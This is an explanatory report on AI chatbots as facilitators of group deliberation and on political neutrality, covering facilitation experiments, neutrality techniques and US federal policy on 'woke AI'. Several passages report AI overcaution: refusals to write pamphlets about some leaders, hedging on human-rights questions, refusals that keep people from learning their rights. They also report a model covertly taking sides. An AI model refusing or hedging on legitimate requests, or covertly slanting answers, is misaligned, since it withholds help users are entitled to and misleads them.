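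Córdova, Chiang and colleagues got a better result in a newer study, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026). They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. Each member knew six of each candidate's ten ratings, four that everyone knew and two that no one else did. The facilitator, GPT-5, could see the conversation but not the ratings. It checked for new messages every ten seconds and decided whether to summarise, encourage a quiet member or argue against an early consensus. In some groups it posted to everyone, and in others it messaged each member privately.

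All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 unaided groups (33%). With GPT-5 as facilitator, they did so in 26 of 46 groups (57%), whether it wrote publicly or privately. The improvement is substantial for a facilitator that didn't know the answer, but the estimate is imprecise.

Some of the improvement may come from more agreement rather than better judgement, because a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously. Suppose 60 of every 100 unaided groups are unanimous and 33 of those (55%) are right. The effect Córdova and colleagues estimated would raise the number of unanimous groups to about 87. If the same 55% of unanimous groups were right, 48 groups would count as correct instead of 33.

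Groups with the public facilitator also shared more private facts about the best candidate than unaided groups did (an average of 2.3 out of six, compared with 1.7), so they probably had a better basis for their choice. Groups with the private facilitator shared an average of 1.9, which isn't clearly more than unaided groups, but they were right as often as groups with the public facilitator. In those private-facilitator groups, GPT-5 may mainly have helped a member who had worked out the answer to convince the others.

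Differences between the tasks could explain why one study found an improvement and the other didn't. In the hiring task, each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so groups didn't begin with a shared mistake. Participants also knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, while the groups choosing a city had to decide for themselves how much each fact mattered. The facilitators differed too. GPT-5 is newer, challenged early agreement, and spoke when it judged that it could help, whereas GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds. Researchers would have to test both facilitators on the same task to learn which differences mattered.

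An AI can help more directly by supplying facts. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), an AI agent contributed information while small teams predicted the winners of baseball games. Across 58 group forecasts, the average error was 25% lower with the agent. Anyone can check such forecasts after the game. An AI that supplied facts about the main street might improve residents' forecasts of injuries in the same way, but it couldn't settle their disagreements about values.

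### What participants noticed

People often liked having a facilitator, but the reasons they gave didn't always match the measurements. In the charity experiment that compared instructions, participants preferred rounds with Gemini to the round without a facilitator. When explaining their choice, 90 of those who preferred the summariser and 106 of those who preferred the troubleshooter mentioned inclusion, saying for example that the facilitator "made sure everyone was heard".

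Yet with Gemini, the three members didn't divide the messages more evenly, reported feeling about as heard as they did without it, and sent one fewer message in total. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion. They also write that participants trusted the process more with a facilitator, but they didn't ask about trust in their questionnaire, and participants rated their satisfaction and the group's effectiveness no higher.

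"Illusion" may be too strong. The people who praised inclusion had already said they preferred a facilitator, so they don't represent everyone. Counting messages can also miss a benefit, because a quiet member who speaks once may have more influence if the facilitator makes sure the others respond. The researchers didn't measure whether this happened.

Whether an AI appears to broaden participation depends on how researchers measure it. Vuk and colleagues found that their bot didn't make members' shares of the messages more even. Alsobay and colleagues found that GPT-4o got more people to contribute at least one fact, which can happen even if a few members still do most of the talking. At a town meeting, hearing at least once from a disabled man who parks outside the pharmacy may matter more than giving everyone equal time.

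People don't necessarily prefer the facilitator that writes the least. In the comparison of models, Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote the least and participants wrote slightly more with it than with the others, but they liked it least. Gemini wrote an average of 539 words per round, over four times as many as the three participants combined.

Impressions can also be too negative. In the larger experiment by Vuk and colleagues, groups with the bot mentioned more arguments, but their members thought they had less opportunity to take part, and most versions of the bot made the discussion seem less representative. Hearing about a missing viewpoint may have made people notice who wasn't there, or they may just have disliked the interruptions.

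Participants also couldn't tell how well their group had decided. Most groups in the city task chose the wrong city, but their members generally thought they had done well, with or without a facilitator. People correctly rated GPT-4o as better than the human facilitators at drawing out information, but this didn't mean their group had reached a better decision. In the hiring task, participants preferred the public facilitator to the private one on seven of eight questions, although both led to the same number of correct decisions.

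*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), a study of pairs who talked with an AI agent, found that people can be more polite to the agent when a partner is present. The pairs did question the agent's contributions and discuss its biases, but some people admitted that they held back or softened their criticism because their partner was watching. This could reduce any advantage a group has over one person in noticing when an AI is leading it in the wrong direction. At a town meeting, for example, several residents could each doubt an AI facilitator's summary and say nothing because nobody else has objected.

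## What makes AI input fairer, and who should set the standard?

A town can't get a perfectly neutral chatbot, but it can make the one it uses fairer. Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques for this. Four apply to a single answer, three to everything one chatbot writes, and one to the range of chatbots available. They judged whether each technique keeps answers useful, avoids harm, is easy to understand, treats viewpoints fairly and leaves users in control of what they read.

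| Technique | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair | User in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Avoidance | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| All reasonable views | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Labelling an answer's slant | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Treating users alike | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Matching the user | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Disclosing a chatbot's slant | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
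| A diversity of chatbots | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. No technique that the researchers consider safe leaves the user in control. A council therefore has to decide how far to trust residents with arguments that might mislead them.

### Refusing, avoiding, balancing and labelling

*Refusal* means that the chatbot gives no answer. For example, it might decline to discuss a resident's question, "Should we close the main street to cars?" Although a single empty answer can't be slanted, a pattern of refusals can be. AP's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that in the Oversight Board's study of chatbots and political leaders, Claude agreed to make a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined to make one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's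 leader. Refusal can also keep people from learning their rights, such as what parking the council must provide for a disabled resident.

*Avoidance* means giving a related answer that is at least a set distance from the one the user would prefer. Fisher and colleagues intend this to cover harmless facts, such as the length of the street. But their formal definition is too loose, because it also covers a speech against closure, which is far from what a supporter of closure wants to hear. Even a chatbot that states a plain fact, such as "The street has been open to cars since 1950", may seem to be defending the way things are.

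Li and colleagues' experiment with a strictly neutral chatbot suggests that some restraint helps. But the chatbot also asked people about their own reasons, which is much more useful than changing the subject.

Under *reasonable pluralism*, the AI gives a set of answers, one for each reasonable view. For the street, these might be the cases for closing it, keeping it open and running a trial. This technique has the best supporting evidence, from the balanced replies that Stray and colleagues tested and the neutral instructions that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tried. Its drawbacks include long answers and the risk of false balance. According to Harrison, Hall adds that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo. For example, the street would stay open to cars if residents read two equally good cases and did nothing.

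*Output transparency* means labeling each answer with a description of its bias, for example "This answer says more about injuries than about trade." The model could write the label itself, but Fisher and colleagues warn that it might repeat the bias it was supposed to report. In 2025 they knew of no software designed to detect political bias in answers.

The evidence on labels is mixed. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about political bias weakened a chatbot's influence, but telling people that an AI wrote the text made no clear difference in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the eight techniques, *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), links to another brief titled *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*. Naming the missing point in the label might work better, since residents could look it up, but none of these experiments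 tested this.

### Treating users alike, or matching them

*Uniform neutrality* means that a chatbot gives roughly the same answer whatever information it has about the user. It also means treating similar subjects alike, so a model that expresses warmth or coldness toward Trump should do so equally toward Barack Obama. The council can achieve the first part by publishing one answer for everyone. Switching off the chatbot's memory probably helps less, because memory made little difference in the Princeton audit.

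Treating users alike gets more favourable ratings than any other technique in the table, but it doesn't guarantee balance, because a chatbot that tells every resident the street should be closed still treats them alike. Treating users alike also makes answers less relevant, since a resident who uses a wheelchair gets the same paragraph on parking as everyone else.

*Reflective neutrality* takes the opposite approach by giving each user a model that shares their bias. Fisher and colleagues named it after the practice of therapists who repeat a patient's thought back to stay neutral. The chatbot would treat drivers and cyclists equally by agreeing with both.

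Matching is a poor way to prepare people for deliberation, because agreeable chatbots made opinions more extreme in experiments by Rathje and colleagues. But a resident who struggles to write could legitimately use such a chatbot to help put her own case into words, as long as participants also hear from people who disagree with her.

### Disclosing the slant, and offering a choice

*System transparency* means telling people which way a chatbot leans in general. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label", modelled on food labels. It would report a model's leanings on dimensions such as economic issues, social issues and attitudes to the establishment. It would also describe the training data and the people who built and tested the model. There would be separate labels for different countries and languages.

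The researchers offered a mock label but didn't test whether anyone would read it or choose differently because of it. The label would also need reliable numbers, but rankings vary so much between tests that whoever chose the test would largely determine what the label showed. Fisher and colleagues also acknowledge that noticing a slant doesn't reliably protect people from it.

*Neutrality through diversity* relies on many chatbots with different biases, and formally requires the variance of their answers to exceed some threshold. The idea goes back to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in 1919 that the best ideas win through competition.

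Variance in chatbots' views doesn't guarantee that both sides are represented. Suppose five chatbots score 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 on a scale from −2 (strongly against closure) to +2 (strongly for it). The variance is 0.5, the same as for scores of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, but no chatbot in the first set argues against closure. Real chatbots are closer to the first set, at least on American politics, where most lean the same way.

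Showing residents answers from several models may still catch omissions. If three chatbots each omit deliveries 30% of the time, independently, all three will omit them only about 3% of the time. If they were trained on the same web pages and always omit deliveries together, the figure is still 30%. The real figure is probably somewhere in between. Participants in the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall compared answers side by side, but the researchers didn't test whether this leads to better decisions.

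Hall suggests that companies could offer models with different political views, so that no single model sets the values for everyone. He also worries that people would choose the model that matches what they already believe. A group is better placed to use such models than a person alone, because it can require everyone to read answers from more than one.

Teaching people about AI is another possible remedy, but the evidence is weak. In the experiment with partisan versions of GPT-3.5, the researchers only asked people how much they already knew about AI. A proper test would give a short lesson to some residents chosen at random, then show everyone the same slanted answer.

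### Matching the technique to the question

Fisher and colleagues recommend suiting the technique to the question. In one version, a developer writes a decision tree. The model answers factual questions directly, such as where to vote, and presents all the reasonable views on questions of opinion. If it can't give a balanced overview, it avoids answering. The tree is easy to inspect, but rigid. A developer can instead use people's choices between answers to guide the model. This method adapts better to unusual questions but can favour the majority.

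The researchers also tested how models from 2024 and early 2025 handled different kinds of question. On political opinions, they wanted models to give several views, and GPT-4o did so on 99.3% of questions. On human rights, they wanted a plain answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too cautious, giving several views 68.8% of the time and avoiding the question another 16.7%. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side on about 21% of the opinion questions without saying so. Small differences in these results mean little, because GPT-4o sorted all the answers, including its own, and a human check of a small sample found only 75% agreement. Stanford HAI's brief calls for more research on which techniques are feasible and which ones users value.

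### What a group can do

When deciding about the street, the council should start by asking for things that people can check. The Danish researchers who tested chatbots before an election advised against using them to choose a party, partly because nobody can see why a chatbot recommends one. The University of Copenhagen quotes one of the researchers, Stephanie Brandl, as saying that this makes the answers nearly impossible to assess critically. An answer that just says "Close the street" has the same problem, but people could check a list of comparable towns that gave what happened to trade in each and where the figures came from.

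The council can also give the AI the arguments residents have already made and ask what is missing, much as Vuk and colleagues' bot looked for gaps in a discussion. And the council can ask for the strongest case for each side, without a word limit. Someone should still check the facts in both cases, because one may contain more errors than the other.

How residents phrase a question matters too. Someone who thinks closing streets puts shops out of business would learn more by asking for the towns most likely to prove her wrong than for examples that support her view.

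Residents should probably write down their own views before they read anything from the AI. The council can then give everyone the same briefing. During the meeting, the AI should raise neglected points and leave proposals to people, especially numerical ones, which may have swayed groups in the charity experiment. These recommendations are inferences, because none of the experiments compared an AI that spoke early with one that spoke late.

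Before publishing a briefing, a clerk should run the question several times. If one reply in five leaves out deliveries, running the question once leaves an 80% chance of missing the problem, while running it ten times reduces that to 11%. The clerk should also save the exact question, the instructions, the date and the name of the model, because companies change their chatbots without notice.

The people on the losing side at the meeting are the best judges of the AI's summary. After the meeting, the clerk should ask them whether the summary gives their reasons as well as how many of them there were. If they say it doesn't, the council can correct the text before it votes.

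### The American order on "woke AI"

Each of these remedies requires someone to decide what counts as neutral. In the United States, the federal government has claimed part of that role. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order restricting which language models federal agencies may buy.

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* sets out two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, prioritise historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan tools that "do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments"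 in a model's answers unless the user prompted those judgements or can readily see them.

The second principle is less strict than it sounds. Because it includes the word "intentionally", it mainly tests for neutrality of aim, so a slant that a model picked up from its training text may not violate it. Vendors can also meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. In practice, the government will often accept what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency in place of neutral answers.

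The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". It required agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing rules by March 11, 2026. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a way to report answers that break the principles. They can also ask for system prompts, bias test results and details of any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. The guidance exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them where feasible. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

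Agencies are putting the order into practice in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, released its contract clause in the autumn of 2026. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that technology companies had objected to the drafts. The final version mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan judgements, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually, and must report within seven days any changes that materially increase bias. The clause took effect on October 19, and the law firm Wiley expects formal rulemaking to follow, according to its alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

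The Pentagon kept closer to the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo that calls compliance with the White House's directives mandatory and supplies contract templates that each part of the department can adapt.

Enforcement is the weak point. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. A coalition that included her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told OMB that xAI's Grok broke the order, citing its claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent scepticism about the Holocaust death toll. As of March 2026, Grok was still in wide use across the government, including on a Defense Department platform open to more than three million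 people. Hickok also notes that complaints usually go to the vendor. OMB told agencies to let their staff report bad answers, but it didn't require anyone to publish the reports.

### Can a demand for neutrality be slanted?

The government has a good case for setting terms as a buyer. It is spending public money, voters can remove it, and it is large enough to make companies hand over documents that a town council would never get to see. Some of its complaints are also about plain errors, such as the order's example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in its pictures.

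But every example in the order concerns slant from the left. Its definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, and some questions about these are factual. Researchers can, for example, send employers identical job applications under different names and count the replies. A truthful model would report the results, whatever they were. A vendor worried about its contract might prefer the model to hedge, and the order's second principle would then conflict with its first.

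The President's language adds to this worry. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him saying that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts his approach with that of President Biden, whose own AI order warned that careless use of AI had worsened discrimination. Biden's government wanted to remove unequal treatment, but Trump's considers much of that effort biased. A chatbot that followed the government's definition of bias would have had to change after the 2024 election, even though the evidence on discrimination had stayed the same.

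The quiz results that Brookings reported show little sign so far that the pressure has changed most models. However, GSA's clause lets the government apply more pressure by testing models for "unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and by suspending their use at any time. Vendors can't know in advance what the government will count as ideological.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, proposed going beyond government purchases. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports the FTC's reasoning that consumers expect AI to aim at the truth, so a company that secretly steers answers for ideological reasons may be illegally deceiving them. The executive order had said the government should be hesitant to regulate how private companies' models work.

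The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law, which aims to prevent discrimination. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports the agency's statement that companies may break federal law by training chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers. The FTC also argues that federal rules override Colorado's where the two conflict. One government could therefore regard a change to a model as removing bias while another regards the same change as adding it.

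Companies could avoid the charge of deception by disclosing the steering. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* says they would have to tell users clearly and repeatedly that a system puts certain objectives ahead of what users expect. Disclosure would make the steering honest, but the experiments with warnings suggest that much of its influence would remain.

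Civil liberties groups want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the judge of what is true. In a joint comment, EFF (2026) and its partners support action against real deception but oppose officials dictating what private speakers may say. Their distinction is useful. If a company advertises a neutral chatbot but secretly instructs it to favour closing streets, it has deceived people, and a regulator can prove that from the instructions. But to decide whether an answer about discrimination is ideologically distorted, the regulator must first decide what the right answer is.

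### Companies, auditors and citizens

Developers have the most direct control over a model because they can change it within hours and know far more about it than any outsider. Some publish their standards. OpenAI has listed the five faults it counts as political bias, and Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude website. Fisher and colleagues suggest that companies could go further and adopt a voluntary code of conduct, as journalists have done. American companies have free speech rights, which limit how far a government can overrule them.

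A company profits when users like its answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Fisher and colleagues add that a few large companies hold most of the power, and that their interests may differ from the public's. Published rules also help only if companies keep publishing them. Hickok reports that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual document describing its risks, and that the document for Grok 4.1 didn't mention bias.

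Independent auditors can find what companies miss. The Oversight Board, for example, asked for a pamphlet about the king of Thailand. A company that tests whether its model treats the American left and right alike may never try that. Hickok wants a public register of the systems agencies use, public reporting of problems, and independent evaluation of models before agencies buy them. She interviewed more than 20 purchasing officials, who all agreed that evaluations should be independent.

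But an auditor also has to choose the questions and define slant. GPT-5.5 looked far less slanted after a critic changed the Washington Post's test. Auditors can also have their own interests. For example, Meta, which competes with Anthropic, set up the Oversight Board. These are reasons to have several auditors who publish their questions and the full answers, so that others can repeat the tests and debate them.

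The remaining option is to let citizens judge, as under Stray's rule of maximum equal approval. Hall proposes that companies regularly survey small groups of users and train AI judges on the results, if AI becomes good enough at predicting what people perceive. A panel has a better claim than a company or a minister to say whether an answer treats its members' views fairly, but it has no special authority on factual questions, such as how many injuries a closure would prevent. Stray and colleagues collected ratings of finished answers, so their study doesn't show how a chatbot trained on a panel's ratings would behave.

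No single authority is well suited to setting the whole standard. Governments can reasonably require companies to disclose their test results and the instructions they give their AI systems, and independent testers can check both. Factual claims should be judged against the evidence, whoever is in office. The people who hold the values at stake can best judge the balance between them, and for a street closure those are the town's residents.

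A town panel would be cheap but imprecise. If 50 supporters and 50 opponents of closure rated the AI's briefing, and a little over half of each group approved, the margin of error on the gap between the groups would be about 20 percentage points. The panel could detect a briefing that one camp finds outrageous, but not one that leans slightly. The council would also have to choose the panel in a way both camps accept, such as drawing names at random from each, or the traders will object to the panel itself.
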